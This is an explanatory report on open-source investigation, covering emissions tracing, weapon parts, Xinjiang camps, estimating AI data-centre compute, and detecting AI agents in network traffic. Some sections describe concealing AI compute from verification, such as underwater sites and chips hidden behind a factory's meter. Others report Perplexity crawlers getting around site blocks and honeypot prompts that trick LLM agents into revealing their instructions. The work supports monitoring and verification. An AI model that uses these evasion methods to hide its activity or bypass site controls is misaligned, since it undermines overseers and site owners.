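Finding the region required stations close enough to detect the gas before it mixed into the rest of the atmosphere. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind blew from a source, the concentration at a station rose for a few hours or days. The researchers used computer models to trace the air back along its path, then calculated which map of emissions best reproduced the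 peaks.

Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but large areas of the world have no station near enough to detect their emissions.

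Air samples could not show who was using CFC-11 or why. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted and visited Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The agency published these findings in *Blowing It* the year before the regional study appeared, so its investigators could not have used that study's wind models to decide where to look. Chinese inspectors also found illegal production and use, but too little to explain the measurements.

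Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, returning close to their level before the rise. In eastern China, emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below the annual average for 2014–2017. Old foam would have kept leaking regardless of enforcement, so a sudden drop after publicity and inspections is good evidence that the extra gas came from new production. Measurements from the same stations also showed that emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had fallen a year or two earlier. Nobody identified most of the factories that made the gas, and the measurements don't show whether senior officials knew about them.

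### Taking Russian weapons apart

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, sends teams to photograph missiles and drones that have crashed in Ukraine, open the housings and record the markings on every circuit board. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has done similar work. Its *Silicon Lifeline* (2022) reported at least 450 different foreign-made components in 27 Russian military systems. American companies had made most of the components.

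A chip usually carries its maker's logo, a part number and a code for the date or batch. An engine or a camera may also have a serial number. A manufacturer can use a serial number to look up an engine's first buyer, but a batch code may cover thousands of identical chips that went to several distributors. Someone had ground the markings off some parts.

Date codes are useful even when the buyer is unknown, because a weapon can't be older than its newest part. Conflict Armament Research examined a North Korean missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 and recorded 290 foreign components. It concluded from the date codes that the missile couldn't have been assembled before March 2023. The newest parts had reached North Korea, gone into a missile and travelled to the front within about ten months, despite years of sanctions. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missiles carry numbers that include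 a production date. Two that hit Kyiv in November 2022 were made that summer and autumn, so Russia was still building them months after new export controls came in.

To trace a part further, investigators write to its maker and ask who bought it. The maker can often name an authorised distributor, which may have legally sold the part to a smaller dealer. After one or two more sales, the trail usually ends at a trading company, often in Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, that has closed or does not reply. None of these firms has to show its sales records to outsiders.

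Investigators can also start from the Russian end. For *The Orlan Complex* (2022), RUSI worked with Reuters and the Russian news outlet iStories to trace the supply chain of the Orlan-10, a reconnaissance drone. They used customs records to connect importers close to its manufacturer in St Petersburg with suppliers abroad, including one in Hong Kong. The wreckage shows that the drone contains a certain model of chip, and the customs records show that an importer bought that model, but they usually don't show that the chip in the drone was one the importer bought.

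The name on a component therefore usually identifies its maker but is poor evidence of who supplied the Russian military, because the part may have come from old stock, another machine or a counterfeiter. Teams can also examine only the weapons that land intact enough to study and that Ukraine lets them see, so their counts of parts do not measure how much Russia imports.

### The Xinjiang detention camps

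From 2017 China detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, in its far west. Police followed and obstructed the few foreign journalists who went there. Outsiders learned about the detentions mostly from people who had left and from four kinds of trace: tenders, satellite images, gaps in an online map and leaked police files.

In 2018 the German researcher Adrian Zenz collected public tenders in which local governments in Xinjiang sought builders for "re-education" facilities. The tenders were worth about 680 million yuan and listed walls, watchtowers, barbed wire and surveillance systems. Agence France-Presse found that authorities in one county had ordered 2,768 police batons and 1,367 pairs of handcuffs. The tenders included places and dates and strongly indicated what the facilities were for, but they did not show whether the facilities had been built or held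 anyone.

Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, used satellite images to answer the first of those questions. He looked up locations from the tenders and found new compounds with the walls and towers that the tenders had specified. These compounds became the known examples for a wider search.

Journalists working with BuzzFeed News then noticed that Baidu, a Chinese online map, showed blank grey squares over camps they already knew about. Xinjiang had about 5 million of these squares, many over military bases, power stations and other sensitive places, so a blank square was very weak evidence of a camp but still useful for deciding where to look. The team limited its search to squares near towns and main roads, since a camp needs staff and supplies, and inspected about 10,000 locations in uncensored images from other companies.

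In August 2020 they reported 268 fortified compounds built since 2017. Tenders, academic research or visits by journalists supported the identification of 92. The other 176 were identified from satellite images alone, so any single one of them is less certain than the total, which a few mistakes would change very little.

In May 2022 Zenz and a group of news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker had taken from police computers in two counties. The files included photographs of more than 2,800 detainees, pictures of guards holding batons over shackled prisoners, and orders to shoot people who tried to escape. The BBC asked Uyghurs abroad for the names and identity numbers of missing relatives and found several of them in the files, matches that a forger would have had difficulty producing.

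Analysts had inferred from walls and towers that the compounds held people by force, and the photographs and orders in the files confirmed this for the places they covered. The files also made it possible to check Zenz's 2018 estimate that between several hundred thousand and just over a million people were in the camps. They showed that in Konasheher county 22,762 people, more than 12% of the adults, had been in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. The same rate among Uyghurs and similar groups across Xinjiang would mean more than 1.2 million detainees.

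That agreement is encouraging, but Konasheher is in the south, where repression was especially heavy, so its rate may not hold elsewhere. The new figure also included prisons, which the old estimate left out. The files contain little about the other compounds on the 2020 list or about what happened after 2018.

The Chinese government changed its account as the evidence accumulated. In August 2018 its delegation told a United Nations committee that there were no re-education centres. By October officials were describing "vocational education and training centres" meant to prevent terrorism, and in December 2019 they said all the trainees had graduated. In response to the satellite studies, state media said some of the supposed camps were schools or government offices, which could be true of individual sites. China dismissed the police files as a smear by hostile forces, and its written reply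 to the news organisations did not address the specific evidence in the files.

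## Estimating an AI operator's computing capacity from buildings, power and chips

A building full of AI chips turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI, a research group, uses these pictures and public records to estimate how much computing capacity a site contains, as described in its *Methodology*. It publishes the estimates in a directory of AI data centres.

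### From a building to a number of chips

Epoch AI usually learns that a site exists from news reports, company announcements or older databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, it learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Epoch's researchers searched Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large new buildings, and recognised them as Amazon's because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

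From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. Cooling units are boxes or towers with fans on top, and they sit on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators stand in rows beside the building. The substation, usually a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, connects the site to the grid. Free images with 10-metre pixels are enough to show when the land was cleared, but counting the fans on each cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

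Permits supply some of the missing information. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, because they pollute the air, and the permit gives their number and size. The generators' combined capacity often indicates the site's peak load, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use.

The next step is to estimate the IT power, which is the electricity that the computers can draw, without cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans predict how much heat it can remove. Then:

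$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The cooling overhead is a little more than 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies. To get the facility's total power, the researchers multiply the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

They then convert power into chips:

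$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

The server overhead covers the other parts of each AI server, such as memory. The IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. Because some chips are much faster than others, the last step expresses the total in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip:

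$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak 8-bit operations per second per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

Suppose a hypothetical building has 100 MW of IT power and is filled with H100s. Each chip draws 700 watts, but a server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 gives about 1,450 watts per chip, so the building holds roughly 69,000 chips.

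Satellite images do not show which chips are inside a building. Unless the operator has disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes that the building holds whatever chips its owner was acquiring about three months before it opened. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the record of a Google site in Nebraska, the first and third buildings have the same IT power, 79 MW. Epoch AI estimates the first, which opened in 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened in 2026, at 111,000. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the third building has newer chips.

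### Checking the cooling estimate against a permit

One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements Epoch AI's model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, about 30 MW a tower. A permit document gives the capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

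$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 211.7 \text{ MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1%, so the permit is good evidence that the researchers measured the towers correctly. But 210.5 MW of cooling is more than two and a half times the 79 MW of IT power that Epoch AI lists for each building at the site. Spare towers or half-empty halls could explain the gap, so the permit gives only an upper limit on the power the computers draw.

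### How large the errors are

The true cooling capacity could be double or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs its equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. When it compared the model's estimates with other figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. But it had adjusted the model to fit these cases, so they are an easier test than a new building would be. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is usually between about 71 and 140 MW.

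The largest published error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size. The resulting estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, and they noticed the mistake because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power. They might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

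Comparing several sources for one site helps to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building, some from direct reports and some from its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At other sites, the cooling method does not work at all. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

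On 3 December 2026 the directory covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. The missing capacity isn't necessarily hidden, since the directory concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten put its coverage at only 15%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September, after an expansion of the research, coverage was 44% across 86 sites. Much of the earlier gap was evidently capacity that nobody had yet looked for.

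### When images contradict the operator

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of two sites with company statements and permits. One site is a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter.

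Khazna's next claim, on 21 April 2025, was that the "steel structures" were complete, which doesn't fit the pictures. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and on 22 August some of the foundation at the eastern end still had no steel above it. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had also promised to open between July and September 2025, but the roof was unfinished then, and by April the company was already giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. An investigator who relied on the original opening date would have dated the site's computing more than a year too early.

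The other site is Colossus, the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs from a dedicated flight over the site in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12. The photographs were strong evidence of how many turbines were there, but a count alone can't show how many were running.

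Memphis also provides a rough check on power estimates. The local utility had published an image marking one planned substation as 150 MW. When a third substation of about the same size later appeared nearby, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, which includes the correct total but is not very informative.

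### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The same method works on sites in countries that publish less. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. It has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, not enough for powerful AI chips, so the researchers excluded them. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

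The researchers next had to decide which of the four buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades are spinning because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026 three buildings showed signs of operation, and the researchers expected the fourth to start by December.

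Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the operating IT power as 170 MW, which is less than three-quarters of 286 MW. One reason is that the researchers multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger development area. They inferred the types and numbers of chips from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents.

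The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of almost four. Part of this uncertainty comes from the cooling model and the rest from the later steps, since no outsider has seen the racks or chips. Even so, Horinger is clearly much smaller than Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, and even at the top of the interval Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

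### How hard it is to hide a data centre

All these operators built in the open. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that the largest sites would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. Building one takes thousands of workers from several organisations (about 3,000 were on site at Abilene in July 2025), and the cooling equipment is too big to miss.

That is convincing for a new site of several hundred megawatts with its cooling outdoors. But most of the directory's sites came from announcements and news reports, so it provides little evidence that a data centre could be found if its owner disguised it.

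Size makes the biggest difference to how easily a data centre can be found. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find one above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

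The 10 MW threshold comes mainly from one automated image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The test was also based on the assumption that no operator was trying to hide its data centres. If an operator does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

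### Subtracting known chips from the total

Investigators can also put a limit on hidden computing without finding any building:

$$\text{hidden chips} \le \text{chips produced} - \text{chips traced to owners}$$

Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners, leaving 4.5 million untraced. They expect that more work could reduce the untraced number to about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

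This bound is very loose. The subtraction gives 4.5 million, and the lower number is a judgement about work that nobody has yet done. Even a million chips, each as fast as an H100, would make a hidden cluster almost as large as Colossus 2. The result is also sensitive to small mistakes, as were the estimates of Soviet weapons spending that subtracted civilian machinery from total output. A 5% error in the production figure would change the result by a million chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that this figure comes from financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales numbers are often unavailable.

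The list of owners can also be wrong. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND estimates that their combined performance equals that of about a million H100s. Anyone who took the proxy for the real customer would have counted all these dies as traced. Even a correct list doesn't show where the chips are. A company or government with a large declared stock could keep part of it in an undeclared building without changing the number of chips that appear untraced.

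### Data centres under the sea

Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company now operates underwater data centres commercially. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a government could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. The site would need 150 to 200 MW of power and 75 to 100 capsules spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

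Outsiders would struggle to find it once it was running. If 200 MW of heat entered a current 100 metres wide, 10 metres deep and moving at 0.17 metres a second, the water would warm by only about 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Most coastal currents are faster and would warm less. A listening buoy might pick up the transformers' hum, at 100 or 120 hertz, from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But the buoy would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum.

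Construction would be easier to notice. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. These are commercial ships that carry tracking transponders, and radar satellites can help identify a ship that has switched its transponder off.

Boat trips for repairs might also give the site away. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and many faults in large clusters require a technician on site. A government could install spare equipment instead of sending boats, but this would take a lot of money and time. Teague and colleagues conclude that an operator trying to hide its computing would do better on land, in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention.

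### Hiding behind a factory's electricity meter

A disguised building on land still needs power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* examines what electricity companies could detect if an operator secretly split a training run among many small sites. Even 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes.

A site that trains AI around the clock is easy to spot if it has its own electricity meter. Its load factor, the average load divided by the peak, is close to 1, while a typical business has a load factor of about 0.5. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Inspectors could visit buildings like these individually.

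The operator would therefore do better to put its chips behind the meter of a much larger business. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW. In an invented example, a factory averages 16.5 MW and peaks at 25 MW, a load factor of 0.66. Adding the chips raises the average to 19.8 MW, the peak to 28.3 MW and the load factor to 0.70. The meter records only the combined draw, and a busier production line could have caused the same change.

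The study assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the chips do, since a larger addition would be noticeable. It estimates that fewer than 1,000 American sites are big enough to hide 3.3 MW. Electricity data can't say which of them has the chips, so someone has to go and look. If inspectors choose hosts at random, and every visit to a guilty host succeeds, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site is roughly

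$$\text{visits} \approx N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/k}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of possible hosts and *k* the number of hidden sites. The study's results imply about 690 possible hosts for 2,048 chips. With one hidden site, inspectors must visit 95% of them, about 660 visits or 329 a year for two years. With 12 hidden sites they need to visit only 22%, or 77 a year.

| Size of training run (operations) | Sites needed with 2,048 chips each | Inspections a year | Sites needed with 16 chips each | Inspections a year |
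|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 | 329 | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 | 329 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 12 | 77 | 1,313 | 267 |

Splitting a run across small sites gives the operator about 235,000 possible hosts, but the operator then needs many more hosts, each with people who might talk. The smallest runs are the hardest to catch. In the study's worst case, where small sites can also be hidden inside very large hosts, finding a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 40,000 inspections a year, more than the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency carries out. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

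These figures are for a government with access to the country's electricity records and the right to enter buildings. Journalists and foreign governments have neither. The calculation also leaves out power generated off the grid, and inspectors would need more visits if they sometimes overlooked the chips.

British Columbia provides evidence that utilities can find small unmetered loads. In the early 2010s, its electricity company compared the power entering each part of the network with the total on customers' meters. The difference led it to illegal cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. Each farm used about as much power as a 16-chip site, and the company cut the theft by more than 80%. But chips behind a paying customer's meter would leave no such difference, so this success is not evidence that utilities could find a well-hidden AI site.

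### What capacity does not show

An estimate of capacity gives the maximum computing that the machines in a building could do. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically average 60 to 80% of their power capacity. The outside of a building also doesn't show whether the chips are training models or running them, and Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* cites research that distinguished training from ordinary use by the rhythm of the power draw, so a meter at the site can help, but outsiders rarely have one.

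It is often unclear who uses a data centre's chips, because AI companies rent computing from cloud companies and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. The Omaha record names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger, but describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

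None of this evidence can show whether an AI agent has misbehaved. A data centre looks the same from above whether its agents are answering customers' emails or breaking into a hospital's network. An agent also uses far too little computing capacity to measure this way. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that running a highly capable model takes at least 8 to 16 chips, or 72 or more for some designs. Sixteen H100s with their cooling would add less than 0.03% to the load of a 100 MW data centre, while the estimate of that load could easily be wrong by 40%.

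Someone who rents those chips from a cloud company builds nothing and buys no hardware. The cloud company has a bill and perhaps a record of the customer's identity, but outsiders see no change in the building. *Signals in the Noise* therefore recommends monitoring agents through their network traffic and tool use instead of hardware.

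## Recognising an AI agent in network traffic and server logs

An AI agent that uses the internet has to send requests to other people's computers. The owners of those computers can record the requests, and the companies that carry the requests can record their size and timing.

### Who can see what

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the website | The visitor's IP address, the time, the pages requested and any text submitted | The agent's instructions and its visits to other sites |
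| Company that filters traffic for many websites | The same details for all its customers' sites | Sites that do not use its service |
| Network carrier | The addresses at both ends, and the size and timing of each encrypted packet | The contents |
| Hosting company whose machines run the agent | The customer's account and where the machines send traffic | Why the machines send it |

An IP address is the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Cloudflare is the best-known filtering company, and 22.7% of websites used it in May 2026, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026).

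An agent in the cloud produces two separate streams of traffic, one between the user and the AI company and another between the company's machines and the websites the agent visits. A carrier near the user can observe only the first. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that monitoring software on an employee's computer can't reach agents that run entirely in the cloud. If the agent runs on the user's computer, its visits come from the user's connection and look much more like the user's own.

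A site's own server log is usually the best of these records for finding out what an agent did there. Later sections examine two cases from 2026 in which such logs are central: OpenAI's agents on public wikis, and the agent activity at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### Signed requests

The strongest evidence of an agent's identity is a cryptographic signature. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing automated requests. Its current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026) of Cloudflare and Google. The agent's provider keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key on the web. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can make one.

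The check works as follows:

1. The agent adds three lines to its request. They contain the web address where its public keys are, a list of what the signature covers (with its expiry time and the key used), and the signature itself.
2. The website fetches the public keys from that address, or uses a recent copy.
3. It picks out the right key and checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.

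If the check succeeds, the request was signed by someone who holds the private key matching a public key published at that address. An impostor without that private key can't produce a new valid signature. But the signature is not evidence that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised what it did. It also doesn't show that an AI model was involved, because an ordinary scripted program can use the same identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes.

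The draft's minimum signature covers the name of the website but not the page or the text submitted. Someone who copied a signed request could therefore attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An investigator who wants to prove that an agent posted a comment should check whether the signature covered the comment. The site also needs to have saved the three lines and the public key at the time, because providers remove old keys.

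A missing signature gives a site almost no evidence about the sender, because most requests carry none, as Meunier and Major note. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first agents that Cloudflare recognised as signing their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, and its guide for website owners, *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, advises them to keep checking IP addresses and browser names as well.

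### Published addresses and declared names

Many AI companies publish the ranges of IP addresses their agents use. A visitor that faked its address wouldn't receive the page, because the website replies to the address given in the request. So when a request comes from a listed address, that is good evidence that it passed through machines the company uses.

A match with a published address range is weaker evidence of who controlled the agent. Cloud companies own many of these addresses and rent them out. Meunier and Major warn that little may tie a published range to the business renting the machines. Tenants also change, so an investigator should compare an old log with the list as it stood on that date.

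Each request also includes a user-agent string, a line in which the visiting software identifies itself. Google's agent, for example, uses the name Google-Agent, and Google publishes a separate list of its addresses, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. Any program can send any name, so the name doesn't prove who sent the request. It is much better evidence when the request comes from an address on Google's list, because an impostor would have to send it through Google's machines.

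Many agents use ordinary browsers based on Chrome. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that these agents' user-agent strings are as generic as those of human visitors.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In 2025 Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity, an AI search service that reads web pages to answer questions, was using undeclared crawlers (programs that fetch pages). Some of Cloudflare's customers had blocked Perplexity's crawlers and complained that it could still get their content. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes the test.

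Cloudflare bought several new domain names, put content on them and did not publicise them, so no search engine had indexed them. Each site's robots.txt file, which sets out what automated visitors may fetch, forbade them to fetch any page. Firewall rules also blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers about their content.

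When the test sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Cloudflare saw requests labelled as Chrome on a Mac from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Across its network, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one, which visited tens of thousands of domains.

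Perplexity rejected the findings in a blog post, *Agents or Bots?*, which suggested that Cloudflare had mistaken the traffic of Browserbase, which rents out automated browsers to many customers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's figure. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it isn't crawling. Google takes a similar view of its own agent, which ignores robots.txt, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's equivalents obey it, according to Search Engine Journal.

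The test is strong evidence that something fetched the hidden pages on Perplexity's behalf. Hardly anyone else knew that the sites existed, and detailed answers about them would otherwise be very hard to explain. Perplexity's point about Browserbase doesn't weaken this evidence, since a contractor working for Perplexity would also be fetching the pages on its behalf.

The figure of 3 to 6 million is much less certain. To get it, Cloudflare had to recognise the same visitor on sites where nobody had asked Perplexity a question. It did this with machine learning and network signals that it did not publish, so outsiders can't check how much of Browserbase's other traffic the figure might include. Cloudflare also sells protection against crawlers, which gave it an interest in the result.

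### Timing, navigation and behaviour

If a visitor has no signature, familiar address or accurate name, the remaining evidence is how its software connects and how it behaves. Two research groups tested this evidence in 2026 by sending known agents to websites the groups controlled and training a classifier to tell the visitors apart.

In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues studied six agents, 30 human volunteers and three traditional crawlers. Each agent made 30 visits to a site with seven test pages. Fayolle and colleagues tested 12 tools, six of them AI agents, on sites they ran from January to May 2026. Their classifier used 1,370 visit records.

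| Signal | Accuracy, Kang and colleagues | Accuracy, Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | – | 59.6% |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | – |
| Way of setting up the encrypted connection | 76.7% | 45.4% |
| Other technical lines in the request | 82.0% | – |
| Browser settings, such as screen size | – | 93.1% |
| Mouse, keyboard and scrolling | 100% | – |
| All signals in that study | 100% | 99.3% |

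The columns aren't directly comparable, because the tools and the tests differed. Both studies found that connection details alone often failed to identify an agent. In the test by Kang and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT connected in almost the same way, and the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from its connection. The classifier could tell the three apart by how they moved the mouse and typed.

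Wang and colleagues also found behaviour more useful than browser settings for recognising agents. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each on tasks such as booking a flight, and compared them with 56 students. Some agents pasted text in one piece, and some jumped to a button without moving the cursor across the page. The study's classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

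The high score for browser settings in the study by Fayolle and colleagues may come partly from the machines they used. Their human visits and locally run agents used the researchers' own computers, so the classifier could learn to recognise those computers. Kang and colleagues' volunteers also all used a researcher's laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed the details most likely to identify a particular machine, the score for recognising humans from the encrypted connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The students in the study by Wang and colleagues used their own devices, which is a more realistic comparison.

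Most investigators won't have all these signals. A website records mouse movements only if its owner has added a script for it, and an ordinary server log contains only the requests. Timing was fairly accurate for complete visits by agents but poor at recognising humans, for whom it scored 0.54. After three requests, even all the signals together scored only a little over 0.6.

A classifier can also score perfectly in a small test and still have a serious false-alarm rate. Kang and colleagues' full classifier mistook none of 30 people for an agent, but a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of people would have about a 4% chance of doing that well. Suppose 100 of 10,000 visits to a site come from agents and the classifier flags all 100. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it would also flag 990 human visits, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. With a 1% rate, about half of its flags would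 be correct.

A new version of an agent may click or connect differently, so all these signals can change even when nobody is trying to deceive the website. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Fayolle and colleagues tested their classifier on later versions of the agents. An actor can also deliberately imitate some of the signals.

The text a visitor submits is another clue, especially if it describes a task the visitor was given or repeats part of the instructions. But a person could type the same words, so the text is weak evidence unless the investigator has some control over what the visitor is responding to.

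### Honeypots that only a language model would fall for

A honeypot is a decoy system that lets its owner observe whoever attacks it. In late 2024 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, set up honeypot servers to find out whether AI agents were among their attackers (Reworr and Volkov, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2025). The servers used ten IP addresses in several countries, accepted remote logins and appeared in search engines that hackers use.

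Most attackers of decoy servers are simple programs that try the same commands everywhere. To distinguish these from AI agents, researchers hid instructions in a decoy server's login message, files and replies to common commands. One reply mentioned a secret command that required the name of the first US president. A simple program would ignore this, but a language model might type the command with "Washington". The server would then ask it to write a poem about its original purpose, which might reveal its instructions.

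A curious human could also follow the instructions, so the researchers measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most simple programs are just as fast as agents, so a visitor counts as a confirmed agent only if it both follows the instructions and replies quickly.

In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, including 8 potential agents, or roughly one in a million. One of the 8 often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. Six more potential agents in another 8.5 million attempts are too few to show a trend, and totals from a year ago are poor evidence of how common such attacks are now.

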